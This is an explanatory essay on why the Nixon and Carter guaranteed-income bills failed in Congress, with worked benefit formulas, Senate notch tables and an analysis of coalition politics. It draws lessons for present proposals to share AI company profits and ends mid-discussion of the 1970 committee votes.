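# What the defeat of US guaranteed-income bills in the 1970s teaches about promises to share AI profits

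## What is a guaranteed income, and why compare it with promises to share AI profits?

A guaranteed income is a government promise that a household's income will not fall below a set amount. US presidents Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter each proposed a national guaranteed income between 1969 and 1978. Congress enacted neither, although the House of Representatives approved Nixon's. In 2026, AI companies, senators and the US president talk about sharing AI profits with the public. The bills of the 1970s show in detail what can happen to such a promise in Congress.

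The comparison is loose. Nixon and Carter would have used general tax revenue to pay poor families, while the AI plans would pay everyone with money from a few companies, through taxes or binding commitments. The Senate Finance Committee's *Material Related to H.R. 16311* (1970) reprints the administration's forecast that Nixon's Family Assistance Plan would pay 3.7 million families in 1972, at the expense of taxpayers in general. Nearly every voter would gain something from an AI dividend, but the handful of firms funding it would have a strong reason to resist. The money is also less certain, because the very large profits that the AI plans would share mostly lie in the future, whereas the Treasury already had its revenue in 1970.

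### How a negative income tax works

Any guaranteed income needs a rule for what happens when a family starts to earn. The main welfare program of the 1960s, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, had a bad one. In principle a family lost a dollar of benefit for every dollar it earned, until Congress loosened the rule in 1967. A negative income tax is a guaranteed income that pays the full amount to a family with no earnings and then shrinks gradually as earnings rise:

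benefit = guarantee level − reduction rate × countable earnings

The guarantee level is the yearly benefit for a household with no other income. Countable earnings are what remains after the program ignores an initial amount of pay. The reduction rate is the share of each extra countable dollar that comes off the benefit. The benefit reaches zero at the break-even point, which equals the guarantee level divided by the reduction rate, plus the ignored pay.

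The version of the Family Assistance Plan that the House passed in April 1970 offered $500 a year for each of the first two family members and $300 for each additional member, or $1,600 for a family of four. It excluded the first $720 of annual earnings and reduced the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar after that. A family of four whose father earned $2,000 would have had $1,280 in countable earnings. Half of that is $640, so the family would have received $1,600 − $640 = $960.

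| Yearly earnings | Countable earnings | Benefit | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $720 | $0 | $1,600 | $2,320 |
| $2,000 | $1,280 | $960 | $2,960 |
| $3,320 | $2,600 | $300 | $3,620 |
| $3,920 | $3,200 | $0 | $3,920 |

The Senate committee's staff calculated the same payments of $960 and $300 for earnings of $2,000 and $3,320, the latter being a year of full-time work at the minimum wage. Representative H. Allen Smith of California summarized the House committee's report in the debate of 15 April, printed in the Congressional Record (1970). He gave the same $500, $300 and $1,600, but he applied the $720 allowance to each adult, while the Senate staff applied it to the family as a whole. This makes no difference for a household with one earner, but Smith's reading would raise the break-even point to $4,640 for a couple who both worked. The Richard Nixon Foundation's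 *Early Groundwork for Entitlement Reforms* gives the cutoff as $3,920, which is consistent with one allowance per family.

The $1,600 guarantee covered only 43 percent of the poverty line for a family of four, which the bill itself put at $3,720. Most states already paid families on welfare more than $1,600, and the bill required those states to make up the difference. These state supplements also shrank as earnings rose, so families would have lost benefits faster than the federal formula suggests. In a state with a $3,000 standard, a mother of three who earned $2,000 would have received $960 from the federal government and $1,187 from the state. Her $1,280 of countable earnings would have reduced her benefits by about $853, or two-thirds of those earnings. Food stamps could add to these losses. *The Family Assistance Plan*, an economists' evaluation, warned that the combined reduction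 rate of food stamps and the guarantee might well discourage work. It recommended turning food stamps into cash, which would have raised the guarantee to roughly $2,400.

Nixon denied that his plan was a guaranteed income. He told the country in August 1969 that a guaranteed income would assure everyone of a minimum whether or not they were willing to work, whereas his plan required most family heads to register for work or training. It also covered only families with children. By the definition used here, the plan was still a guaranteed income for the families it covered, provided they met the registration requirement.

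### Where the idea came from

The economist Milton Friedman named and popularized the negative income tax. In his 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom*, he proposed paying $300 a year to a person with no income, and he later suggested $1,500 for a family of four (Guerra-Pujol, 2020, *Guaranteed Income*). The British campaigner Juliet Rhys-Williams had proposed a similar scheme earlier.

Friedman started from the tax code, under which exemptions and deductions let a family of four earn $3,000 before owing income tax. A family with less income than that could not use all of its allowances, and Friedman proposed paying it half of the unused amount. A family with no income would get $1,500, and one with $2,000 would get $500. He wanted these payments to replace most of the welfare state, including public housing, farm price supports and, eventually, old-age insurance.

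James Tobin, an economist at Yale, proposed a more generous plan than Friedman's. *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals* (Peel, 1968), a paper for the Library of Congress, compares the two plans for a family of five. Friedman's guarantee was $1,850, with a reduction rate of one-half and a break-even point of $3,700. Tobin's was $2,000, with a rate of one-third and a break-even point of $6,000. The guarantees differed by only $150, but a family earning $3,000 would have received $350 under Friedman's plan and $1,000 under Tobin's. Estimates of the gross annual cost were $7 billion to $9 billion for Friedman's plan and up to $14 billion for Tobin's.

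Every version of the plan faced this trade-off between a decent guarantee, a strong reward for work and a low cost. A higher guarantee costs more. So does a lower reduction rate, which lets workers keep more of what they earn but extends the benefit to families much further up the income scale. Critics could therefore attack any version for whichever goal it had compromised.

By 1968 many economists supported the general idea of a guaranteed income. John Kenneth Galbraith, Harold Watts, Tobin, Paul Samuelson and Robert Lampman wrote an open letter, dated 27 May 1968, which 1,228 economists signed. It asked that everyone have "an income no less than the officially recognized definition of poverty", as quoted in Jacobin's *Nixon’s Basic Income Plan* (2016). Friedman did not sign. Guerra-Pujol thinks the most likely reason is that the letter also called for income supplements, which implied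 keeping the programs Friedman wanted to abolish. If so, the idea's most famous advocate and its largest group of supporters already disagreed about its purpose more than a year before Nixon proposed his plan.

Another argument for a guaranteed income, and the one closest to today's talk of AI, was that machines would soon end most jobs. The economist Robert Theobald made this argument in *The Nation* in 1963. According to vanden Heuvel (2013), in *This Week in 'Nation' History*, Theobald believed that abundance had become the main economic problem, that the gains would go to the rich, and that only a "basic living guarantee" for every citizen would solve this problem. He wrote that "no conceivable rate of economic growth" would prevent unemployment from rising.

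Theobald's plan reflected his premise. It guaranteed a family of four $3,400 and let it keep only 10 cents of each dollar it earned, a reduction rate of 90 percent. Friedman thought 50 percent was the highest workable rate. The rate hardly mattered to Theobald, because an incentive to work does little when there are no jobs.

In March 1964 Theobald, the chemist Linus Pauling, the writer Michael Harrington and others sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, "The Triple Revolution" (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). It argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labor, so wages would stop working as a way to distribute what the economy made. The committee asked the government to provide every person and family with an adequate income "as a matter of right". It also wanted wider use of an excess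 profits tax to redistribute income and spread the costs of the transition. This tax proposal is closer to the current AI proposals than anything in Nixon's bill. As evidence, the committee cited official unemployment, which had not yet dropped below 5.5 percent in the 1960s, and estimated that over 8 million people wanted jobs and had none, about twice the official count.

Johnson was already worried about the same thing. That March, in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), he asked Congress for a commission on automation and wrote of "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty". Congress created one in August, which a reviewer in The New York Review of Books said was meant to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and, later, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM.

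Falling unemployment eased most of the fear of automation. The rate was about 5 percent when Johnson signed the law and 3.8 percent when the commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, did ask Congress to study a negative income tax, and named Friedman, Lampman and Tobin as people with concrete plans. But the commission now had a different reason. It wanted an income floor for people who were too old or disabled to work, families without a breadwinner and others whom jobs could not reach, and it noted that these people were not necessarily victims of technology. "Our concern here is for economic progress, not fear of technological change," it wrote.

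The automation argument was largely gone by the time a bill reached the House floor. When Representative Sisk of California opened the debate in April 1970, he named two main aims, keeping poor families together and turning welfare into a program that moved people into work. The idea survived the loss of its most dramatic justification only because it had another. An AI plan that rests on a forecast of mass unemployment could also lose its justification if the unemployment comes later than forecast. A plan that pays out only when profits arrive is safer in this respect, because a year without a windfall doesn't contradict its premise.

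### The AI proposals and three tests for them

Current proposals for sharing AI profits use one of three mechanisms.

- **A company pledge.** An AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, and when the promise is binding it is a windfall clause. It needs no vote in Congress, only a contract or charter that still holds once the money is real.
- **A public fund.** A sovereign wealth fund, meaning a state-owned investment fund, would hold shares in AI companies and use the returns to pay for services or dividends. Its supporters have to settle how the state gets the shares, and then keep later governments from spending them.
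- **A tax.** A compute tax would fall on the chips or computing that train and run AI, and a token tax on the units of text or data that a model processes for customers. Congress would have to pass either one, and a later Congress could repeal it.

The record of the 1970s suggests three questions to put to each of them.

Nixon's bill passed the House by 243 to 155 but died in the Senate Finance Committee seven months later. Some senators objected that $1,600 was too little, and others that the plan cost too much. One way to break a coalition is outbidding, which means opposing a measure because it gives too little and demanding a larger one that cannot pass. Broad support for a general idea, such as the economists' letter, is weak evidence that a bill will pass, because the supporters may be picturing different bills.

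**Can opponents turn evidence against the measure?** In the state with a $3,000 welfare standard, Nixon's plan would have given a father of two $3,000 a year if he had no job, but left him with $2,960 if he worked full time for $2,000, because the state's extra payment did not go to men in full-time work. The plan therefore had a notch, an earnings level at which one more dollar earned costs a family more than a dollar in lost benefits. Quoted alone, the comparison is damning, but the same Senate staff chart showed that the bill would have cut the gap from $1,000 to $40, since under the law then in force the working father got nothing on top of his $2,000. The income experiments, four US trials and one Canadian trial of a negative income tax that began in 1968, later gave opponents more numbers of this sort. A flat payment to everyone has no notch because it doesn't shrink as earnings rise,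 but critics of an AI tax could still point to investment that moved abroad or to recipients who worked less.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who worked on the plan in Nixon's White House, described it as a permanent statute that would have drawn on the Treasury automatically. Congress could still have repealed it, but only by taking checks away from millions of families who were used to getting them. AI profit-sharing has a harder form of this commitment problem, which is that a promise is hard to believe when its maker will later have both the power and a reason to break it. A company that pledges profits it has not yet earned gives up nothing when it signs. If the profits come, the people deciding whether to pay will be running one of the richest firms in the world, and they could break the promise without taking away checks that families already receive.

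## How did the Nixon and Carter bills fail?

Neither president's guaranteed-income bill became law, so later Congresses had no promise to break. Nixon's plan passed the House twice but failed twice in the Senate, first in committee in 1970 and then on the floor in 1972. Carter's plan never reached a floor vote in either chamber.

### Through the House, 1969–1970

Nixon announced the Family Assistance Plan in a televised address on 8 August 1969, and the bill reached the House on 3 October. It went to the Ways and Means Committee because it was technically a tax measure. The committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills of Arkansas, held 18 days of public hearings and expressed strong reservations about the plan on the last day, 13 November. He then moved the committee's work into private sessions until March. Guerra-Pujol considers this one of the two moves that saved the bill, because it took away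 the opponents' public platform.

Mills used the closed sessions to change the bill to his liking. He added a food stamp subsidy and had the federal government pay 30 percent of the supplements that higher-paying states would owe, up to the poverty line. The committee approved the result on 26 February 1970 by 21 votes to 3, which, according to Time magazine, surprised everyone, including Nixon. One of the three opponents was Al Ullman of Oregon, who was chairing the committee when Carter's bill arrived.

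Mills also asked for a closed rule, which bars members from offering amendments on the floor. Representative David Dennis protested that this treated members "as the idiot children of the whole political process". The House adopted the rule on 15 April by only 205 to 183, then passed the bill the next day by 243 to 155. The vote on the rule was probably the more important one. H. Allen Smith, who opposed the bill, pointed out that without the rule some members would have tried to raise the $1,600 guarantee. Each attempt would have forced supporters to choose in public between a larger bill and one that could pass. The Senate has no equivalent of the closed rule.

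### Senator Williams's notches

The Senate Finance Committee opened its hearings on 29 April under Russell Long of Louisiana. Robert Finch, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, presented the plan. On the second day John Williams of Delaware, the committee's senior Republican, turned to charts that Finch's department had prepared at Williams's request. The charts are in the hearing transcript, the Senate Finance Committee's *Family Assistance Act of 1970* (1970).

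Williams wanted the committee to add up everything a poor family received, not just the cash. A family on welfare might also get food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for the poor) and a subsidized apartment. Different agencies ran these programs, and each program had its own income limit. The guarantee shrank smoothly as earnings rose, but some of the other benefits stopped all at once when a family crossed the limit, so its total benefits could drop suddenly.

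The department's figures for a mother of three in Chicago public housing show how this worked. All amounts are dollars a year.

| | Earns $720 | Earns $5,000 | Earns $5,560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 720 | 5,000 | 5,560 |
| Family Assistance payment | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| State supplement | 1,628 | 373 | 0 |
| Food stamps | 312 | 288 | 0 |
| Medicaid, at average cost | 789 | 789 | 0 |
| Public housing subsidy | 1,116 | 1,116 | 1,116 |
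| Taxes | −37 | −443 | −567 |
| **Total** | **6,128** | **7,123** | **6,109** |

As the mother's earnings rise from $720 to $5,000, the family keeps $995 of the extra $4,280, or about 23 cents on the dollar. If her earnings then rise to $5,560, she loses the last $373 of her state supplement and pays $124 more in tax. Losing the supplement takes her off welfare, so she also loses $288 in food stamps and $789 in Medicaid. The family ends up $1,014 poorer than when she earned $5,000, and $19 poorer than when she earned $720.

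*The Failure of Welfare Reform* (Heffernan, 1974) gives the gap as $119, but the department's table gives $19. Corrected tables, which the department issued before the hearings broke off, used a slightly lower state payment and put the gap at $41. When Long asked what logic there could be in such a result, Finch's deputy Robert Patricelli answered that there was none.

The arithmetic behind the case was right, and the department never disputed it. The administration's main defense was that few welfare families lived in public housing (18 percent in Chicago and 8 percent in New York). This defense fails for Chicago because the housing subsidy is the same $1,116 at every earnings level in the table, so removing it lowers all three totals equally and leaves the $19 gap unchanged.

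The defense was much stronger in New York. Williams said that a family earning $9,599 would end up with $8,020, less than the $8,298 of a family earning $720. But $2,052 of that $8,298 was a housing subsidy, which 92 percent of families did not receive. Without it, the family earning $720 would have ended up with $6,246, less than the family earning $9,599. Even families without the subsidy would have hit a cliff at about $6,550, where Medicaid and free surplus food ended.

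A better objection, at least for Chicago, is that the charts counted Medicaid as income, at the average amount the program spent on a family. A healthy family could not spend that $789. If Medicaid is left out, the mother earning $5,560 is $770 better off than the mother earning $720, and the drop between $5,000 and $5,560 shrinks to $225.

The charts also covered only families headed by a woman or an unemployed father. Williams and Long talked about a man deciding whether to take a job or a raise, but a father working full time got no state supplement, so his benefits looked quite different. The witnesses kept trying to say that such notches already existed under the law at the time, but Williams asked them to "forget the present law". He said he wanted to fix the notches, not move them.

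Programs that stack in this way could also cause problems for an AI dividend. Even a flat payment could push a family over the income limits for Medicaid or food aid if those programs counted it as income.

### The redraft and the committee's vote

On 1 May the committee suspended its hearings and sent the plan back, asking for an overall plan that took account of food stamps, public housing and other programs. This was hard for Finch to produce, because the Department of Agriculture ran food stamps and another department ran housing. Long said that day that he wanted to pass a bill, but a day earlier he had asked, "Why don't we junk the whole thing and start all over again?"

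Nixon announced the changes on 10 June, in a statement reprinted in the Senate Finance Committee's *H.R. 16311, The Family Assistance Act of 1970* (1970). The price of food stamps would rise evenly with income, and so would public housing rents, through a separate housing bill. Family health insurance would replace Medicaid for poor families with children. Nixon would not send Congress that proposal until the following year, so the committee had to judge the redraft partly on a program that did not yet exist.

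The redraft also removed the notch that could leave a father better off without a job, but it made some families poorer. The administration dropped federal support for state supplements to unemployed fathers instead of extending the supplements to fathers in full-time work. This put at risk the payments of 450,000 people in 23 states.

In July 1970, the Senate Finance Committee's staff published their assessment, *Material Related to Administration Revision of H.R. 16311*. They calculated how much of each dollar a mother of three would keep if she went from no income to a full-time job at about the minimum wage, or $3,000 a year. The figures leave out public housing.

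| City | Existing law | House bill | June redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 62¢ | 60¢ | 28¢ |
| Wilmington | 71¢ | 67¢ | 23¢ |
| Chicago | 54¢ | 38¢ | 27¢ |
| New York | 60¢ | 44¢ | 30¢ |

The redraft had smoothed the benefit cliffs at higher earnings by taking more from the lowest-paid workers. The table also weakens the administration's claim that existing law was worse. Existing law had its own cliffs and was worse for a father in full-time work, but a mother moving into a minimum-wage job kept more of her pay under it than under either version of the new system.

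Withdrawing the benefits more smoothly could not have helped much, because the package was so large. With no earnings, the Chicago family had $3,228 in cash, $408 in food stamps and $789 in Medicaid, or $4,425 before housing. Phasing all of that out evenly by the time the mother earned $5,560 would have taken about 80 cents of each dollar she earned, and taxes would have taken more. At 50 cents, benefits would have continued until she earned $8,850, which would have put many more families on the rolls and cost far more. Williams had found a real defect, but nobody could fix it without cutting benefits, spending more or abolishing some of the other programs.

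The redraft's new formula would also have stopped welfare families in twenty-two states from keeping some outside income without losing benefits. In California, a family of four with $3,000 of countable income would have received $936 under existing law or the House bill and nothing under the redraft. The staff found that, on a comparable basis, the redraft would cost almost $1 billion a year more than the House bill, although the administration's figures seemed at first to show a saving of $300 million. When hearings resumed on 21 July, Long called it a worse and more costly bill.

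The hearings ran until 10 September. Long had already said that the Senate could consider the plan more thoughtfully after the midterm elections in November. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat, tried to rescue the plan by proposing a year of field tests before it took effect, and Nixon endorsed the tests on 28 August.

On 20 November the 17-member committee rejected the bill by 10 votes to 6. Long voted last and in favor, and Guerra-Pujol notes that he knew by then that the bill had lost. Fred Harris of Oklahoma, who supported a guaranteed income in principle, voted against this one because it did not go far enough. Three changed votes would have sent the bill to the floor.

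Nixon's adviser Moynihan later estimated that at least 60 senators would have voted for the income plan. But when Ribicoff and Wallace Bennett, a Utah Republican, planned to attach it to a Social Security bill in December, the Vice President stood by in case of a tie, a precaution that would have been unnecessary with 60 votes. The Social Security bill also included foreign aid, which provoked a filibuster, and import quotas, which provoked the threat of one. The session ended before the Senate could vote on the income plan.

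### H.R. 1 and the second defeat, 1971–1972

Mills and Nixon tried again in the next Congress with a bill that Mills numbered H.R. 1 to mark its priority. It raised the guarantee for a family of four to $2,400, but much of the increase replaced food stamps, which families on the plan could no longer get. This removed one of the programs in Williams's stack. The bill also raised the reduction rate from one-half to two-thirds, so benefits ran out at earnings of about $4,300.

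The House again barred amendments, except for a vote on striking the income plan from the bill. William Colmer of Mississippi, who chaired the Rules Committee and thought the plan a step toward socialism, had made that vote his condition for agreeing to the closed rule. Time described an odd alliance behind the motion to strike, with conservatives joining liberals such as Ron Dellums of California, who objected that $2,400 was below the poverty level. Mills had told members that they would get no other welfare bill that session. In June 1971 the House defeated the motion by 234 to 187 and passed the whole bill by 288 to 132.

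Then, on 15 August 1971, Nixon himself asked Congress to put off welfare reform for a year as he announced his wage and price freeze. According to Heffernan, Ribicoff believed that this ensured the plan's defeat, because without the president's pressure nobody was left to push for the middle position.

In the spring of 1972 Long's committee replaced the House plan with a work-based one. Parents whom the committee considered able to work, including mothers whose youngest child had reached school age, would no longer qualify for ordinary welfare. Instead, the government would guarantee them a job paying up to about $2,400 a year. Low-paid workers in regular jobs would also get a "work bonus" of 10 percent of their wages, up to $400. Long was willing to spend federal money on poor families as long as the parents worked.

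By summer the Senate had three plans, none with a majority. Ribicoff offered a compromise with a $2,600 guarantee, only $200 above the House figure. Officials in Nixon's administration favored a deal. The Nixon Library's *Welfare Reform*, a guide to its records, lists a 28 June conversation between Nixon and his adviser John Ehrlichman about Ribicoff's amendment. Nixon stayed with $2,400. His opponent in that year's election, George McGovern, had proposed paying every American $1,000, and Heffernan argues that Nixon would not weaken his attack on McGovern by moving toward the liberals.

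The Senate voted in early October 1972. It set Ribicoff's plan aside by 52 to 34 and declined to restore the House version. Senators then agreed to test all three plans, but the negotiators who reconciled the House and Senate bills dropped the tests. These votes by the full Senate are the best evidence against the idea that one hostile committee killed the guaranteed income. They are not conclusive, because by then Nixon had stopped pressing for the plan and an election was a month away. The plan might have done better on the floor in 1970.

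### What Congress enacted instead

The final version of the rest of H.R. 1 passed the House by 305 to 1 and the Senate by 61 to 0, and Nixon signed it on 30 October 1972. It guaranteed an income only to people who were elderly, blind or disabled. Supplemental Security Income, which began in January 1974, replaced the state programs for these groups with a federal payment. The law set the payment at $130 a month for a single person and $195 for a couple. The first $20 of monthly income and the first $65 of earnings did not reduce the benefit, and each further dollar earned reduced it by 50 cents.

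That is a negative income tax with the same reduction rate as Nixon's first bill. Congress had rejected this formula for parents but accepted it for people it did not expect to work. Even the notch objection had little force here, since few recipients were choosing between benefits and a full-time job.

Long's work bonus also survived. Congress adopted a version of it in March 1975 as the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment through the tax system to workers with children. The credit was 10 percent of the first $4,000 of earnings, up to a maximum of $400, and shrank to zero between $4,000 and $8,000. A family whose father earned $2,000 got $200, while the 1970 House bill would have paid $960. A family with no earnings got nothing, while the House bill would have paid $1,600. The credit sent federal money to the working poor, whom Nixon's plan would have newly covered, but it did not guarantee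 them an income. It was temporary until Congress made it permanent in 1978.

### Carter's Program for Better Jobs and Income

On 6 August 1977, Jimmy Carter proposed replacing food stamps, the main welfare program for families and the new Supplemental Security Income with one cash payment that would also cover single people and childless couples. To answer the complaint that a guarantee rewards idleness, he divided the poor into two groups and offered up to 1.4 million public jobs, most at about the minimum wage.

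A family of four in which nobody was expected to work, such as one headed by a disabled parent, would receive $4,200 a year and lose 50 cents for each dollar earned. A family with a parent expected to work would start at only $2,300, but could earn $3,800 before losing anything. If that parent looked for work for eight weeks and the government could not provide a job, the payment would rise to $4,200. Payments to both kinds of family would end when earnings reached $8,400. In the second kind, a father earning $5,500, close to a year's full-time pay at the minimum wage, would lose 50 cents for each dollar above $3,800, or $850 of his $2,300, and end with $6,950 before taxes.

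Carter's plan carefully answered the objections of 1970, since its lower starting payment made work pay clearly better than refusing it. The plan also depended on creating more than a million jobs. In its *Analysis of Carter's Welfare Reform Proposal*, the Heritage Foundation doubted that skills such as killing insects and rodents would lead to permanent private-sector work, and noted that the jobs would be open to applicants whatever their income or assets.

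The dispute over cost did the most damage. Carter had first asked his officials for a plan that cost no more than the existing programs. They arrived at $2.8 billion a year in new spending, but only by subtracting savings they expected elsewhere, for instance from existing public job programs, unemployment benefits and a drive against fraud. The Congressional Budget Office, which Congress had set up in 1974 to make its own estimates, rejected some of these savings and put the net cost at $14 billion or more. Part of the difference arose because it priced the plan for a later year. Still, after that estimate, supporters could no longer present the plan as cheap.

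A special House subcommittee under James Corman of California approved a somewhat more generous version in February 1978. The bill then needed approval from the Ways and Means Committee, where Ullman, now chairman, preferred a smaller and cheaper plan of his own. In the Senate it would have faced Long, who still ran the Finance Committee. Compromise talks continued into June, when Californians voted to cap their property taxes, which made politicians wary of new spending. House leaders gave up on the bill later that month. In 1979 Carter sent Congress a much smaller welfare bill, which the House passed but the Senate never voted on.

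## Why did the supporters of the Nixon plan fall out?

By April 1970 the Family Assistance Plan had the support of the president, a majority of the House and a powerful committee chairman. Widerquist (2024, *Review of The Failed Welfare Revolution*) describes a brief period when the United States seemed bound to adopt some kind of guaranteed income. But the plan's supporters agreed on little except that existing welfare had failed, and the concessions needed to keep one group tended to drive away another.

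### What each group wanted

The House majority came almost entirely from outside the South. Members from the eleven states of the old Confederacy voted 79 to 17 against the bill, while all other members voted 226 to 76 in favor. Party made little difference in the South, where Democrats opposed the bill by 60 to 11 and Republicans by 19 to 6, as Guerra-Pujol reports.

Apart from a few exceptions such as Wilbur Mills, Southern politicians never joined the coalition behind the Nixon plan, even though the South would have received most of the new money. Nixon had counted on that money to win over the region's voters, according to Michelmore's *“The New American Majority” and the Changing Politics of Welfare*, a history based largely on White House papers. But Southern politicians mostly didn't want it on those terms. Herman Talmadge of Georgia, the plan's firmest opponent on the Senate Finance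 Committee, said a guaranteed income "would undermine the best qualities of this nation".

Conservative Republicans disagreed about the plan before Nixon announced it. Law & Liberty's *The Lost World of Ecumenical Republicanism* describes a White House battle between Moynihan, Labor Secretary George Shultz and Finch on one side and Nixon's advisers Arthur Burns and Martin Anderson on the other. Burns wanted to raise the lowest welfare payments, require recipients to work and leave the working poor out. Estimates sent to Nixon put the first-year cost of the Moynihan side's plan at $3.6 billion to $4.2 billion. Burns's plan would have cost about $1.1 billion, including aid to the states. Burns observed that there had been "no clamor by the working poor for income supplements". He was right that the working poor, the largest group of new beneficiaries, had no organization asking for the benefit.

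Conservative writers withdrew their support one at a time. The columnist James Kilpatrick took back his early praise in January 1970, complaining that the plan would put nearly 22 million people on welfare instead of 9.6 million. William F. Buckley came out against it on 15 April, the day before the House vote. Milton Friedman followed in *Newsweek* on 18 May, after the Senate committee had suspended its hearings. He wrote that a negative income tax made no sense if Congress just added it to existing programs, and he objected to Mills's decision to put food stamps back into the package. Friedman and Buckley wanted the plan to replace the other programs, but the Democrats who controlled Congress would not have abolished food stamps, Medicaid and public housing, so the plan's designers could not satisfy both sides.

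Liberal Democrats wanted a higher guarantee and wider coverage. In November 1969 a commission appointed by Lyndon Johnson and led by Ben Heineman gave them an official figure to cite. It supported Nixon's plan in principle but recommended $2,400 for a family of four, 50 percent more than Nixon's $1,600. Senator Abraham Ribicoff proposed a larger minimum and the inclusion of childless couples, but he was willing to settle for less. Other liberals withdrew their support out of party interest. Moynihan had persuaded Nixon to back the plan partly by arguing that it would take the poverty issue from the Democrats, which gave Democrats a good reason to oppose it.

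The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented people on welfare, wanted far more than either the House or the Heineman commission offered. Its position made sense for its members, since a mother of three in Chicago already received about twice the federal guarantee and would have gained nothing from it. Senator George McGovern of South Dakota, who opposed Nixon's plan as early as January 1970, took up a proposal in line with the organization's demands. His campaign version offered $1,000 a person, or $4,000 for a family of four, and families earning up to $12,000 would have gained something, while the House bill stopped paying at $3,920.

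Business groups did little to help. The US Chamber of Commerce was hostile, and in April 1970 Moynihan asked Nixon to have the Postmaster General use his influence with the group. The White House's *Memorandum for Pat Moynihan* (1970) records that Nixon declined because showing strong presidential concern might help opponents defeat the bill. The next day, the House narrowly voted to bar amendments. The Chamber, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Committee for Economic Development, which sent the chairman of Xerox, later testified separately in the Senate.

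The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, also sent a witness, but Nixon's advisers argued more about union members than about their leaders. Shultz thought the plan would calm white workers by finally giving some of them a share of federal aid. Burns warned that it would anger urban white workers earning $6,000 or more, who already resented "handouts". Burns had the better case on the arithmetic, because a worker on $6,000 earned well above the cutoff for the benefit and would help pay for the plan without getting anything from it.

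### How a bill can lose to "too much" and "too little"

Four days before Nixon's speech of August 1969, Vice President Spiro Agnew warned him that the plan would start a bidding war among his opponents in Congress. Agnew was describing outbidding, which can defeat a bill that most legislators prefer to existing law. Suppose that a Senate of 100 members must choose between existing law, a bill like the House's and a larger bill:

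| Senators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Larger bill | House bill | Existing law |
| 30 | House bill | Existing law | Larger bill |
| 40 | Existing law | House bill | Larger bill |

In a vote against existing law, the House bill would win 60 to 40 and the larger bill would lose 70 to 30. But if 11 of the senators who want the larger bill vote against the House bill because it gives too little, the House bill fails 51 to 49 and existing law stays in place, which is the outcome those senators like least.

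Opponents can also get this result without any protest votes. The 40 senators who prefer existing law can vote for an amendment that replaces the House bill with the larger one, and it passes 70 to 30. They then vote with the middle group to defeat the larger bill, again 70 to 30. Only the House had a rule that blocked this maneuver.

In July 1970 Russell Long attacked the redrafted plan both for its "staggering" cost of $9.1 billion and for shortchanging the working poor. An AI dividend would be open to the same two complaints, since its size is a single number that anyone can propose to double.

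Senator Fred Harris, who favored a guaranteed income but voted against the bill in November 1970 as too small, is the usual example of a protest voter. Until then, though, he had been willing to vote for a smaller plan than he wanted. Michelmore reports that Harris cast the only vote for the plan when the committee first rejected it, 14 to 1, on 8 October. He also voted for a compromise that Ribicoff had worked out with the White House.

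Holding out can make sense if defeat leads to a better offer. But the higher guarantee in the 1971 bill was worth less than it seemed, and the president was losing interest.

### Nixon's own retreat

Nixon denied that the plan was a guaranteed income, called it "workfare", and told his speechwriters to address the working poor and taxpayers instead of people on welfare. This worked at first. In a Gallup poll taken a week after the speech, 65 percent of those who knew of the plan approved of it. But the label encouraged people to judge the plan by its work requirement, which Buckley dismissed as "boob-bait for conservatives". The requirement had many exemptions, and the plan would more than double the number of eligible families.

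Nixon's private reasons were tactical from the start. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary entry for 7 July 1969 that the president wanted "the domestic momentum and leftward balance" before a trip to Asia (Nixon Library, 1969). When the House committee approved the bill the next year, Nixon publicly called it "an idea whose time has come" in *Statement About Approval of the Family Assistance Act of 1970* (Nixon, 1970).

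By the summer of 1970, the tone of Haldeman's diary had changed. On 8 July, while planning Agnew's role in the midterm campaign, Nixon worried that Agnew might come across as a "limp guy praising Family Assistance Plan" (Nixon Library, 1970). The most damaging entry, five days later, records that Nixon wanted the administration to make a "big play" for the plan while making sure that it was "killed by Democrats", giving the reason as "can't afford it". Guerra-Pujol points out that Haldeman did not say whether the cost was financial or political.

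Nixon most likely wavered in 1970 and wanted credit for trying whether or not the bill passed. Read alone, the entry of 13 July suggests that he only pretended to support it for the rest of the year, but the notes that his adviser John Ehrlichman took at meetings, which Michelmore uses, make this less likely. On 27 August Nixon told his staff that they must "get something done" or lose the administration's only major social reform. He met five members of the Finance Committee on 2 September, after which Ehrlichman negotiated the compromise with Ribicoff. On 19 December Nixon told his aides to force a Senate vote, even if the Senate had to sit all night every day except Christmas. Republican leaders talked him out of it within days, but he would hardly have pushed for the vote if he wanted the bill dead, unless he was sure of losing it.

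The evidence for 1971 is much stronger. Republicans had done badly in the midterm elections, and conservatives complained that the plan had won them no votes. In April Nixon told his aides to "drop the working poor", the group he had designed the plan to attract. According to the Nixon Library's guide to the White House tapes, he and Ehrlichman discussed a possible veto of welfare reform on 9 June, 13 days before the House passed the bill.

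Two other politicians helped change Nixon's mind. Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, was promoting a plan to cut the welfare rolls and had claimed that Nixon's plan would cost the average taxpayer $275 a year. In July John Connally, the Treasury Secretary, told Nixon that his plan was a "loser" and advised him to denounce welfare and praise blue-collar workers. "Labor are taxpayers," he said. By June 1972 Ehrlichman was writing "HR 1, down the tube, no compromises". That October, as the Senate voted, Nixon said he doubted he would start the plan again.

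Nixon's retreat therefore explains the 1972 defeat much better than the 1970 one, when Republicans on the Senate Finance Committee rejected a deal that his White House had negotiated.

### What the historians blame

Moynihan put much of the blame on liberals. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Other Welfare Reform* summarizes a 1998 article by political scientist Alex Waddan, which similarly argues that liberals "muffed their big chance". Harris's vote in November 1970 supports this view, since the committee's margin was narrow.

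The committee's vote on Ribicoff's compromise that autumn is a better test, because there is a record of who voted which way. The plan would have taken effect nationwide after the year of field tests unless Congress stopped it. The committee rejected the compromise by 9 to 4.

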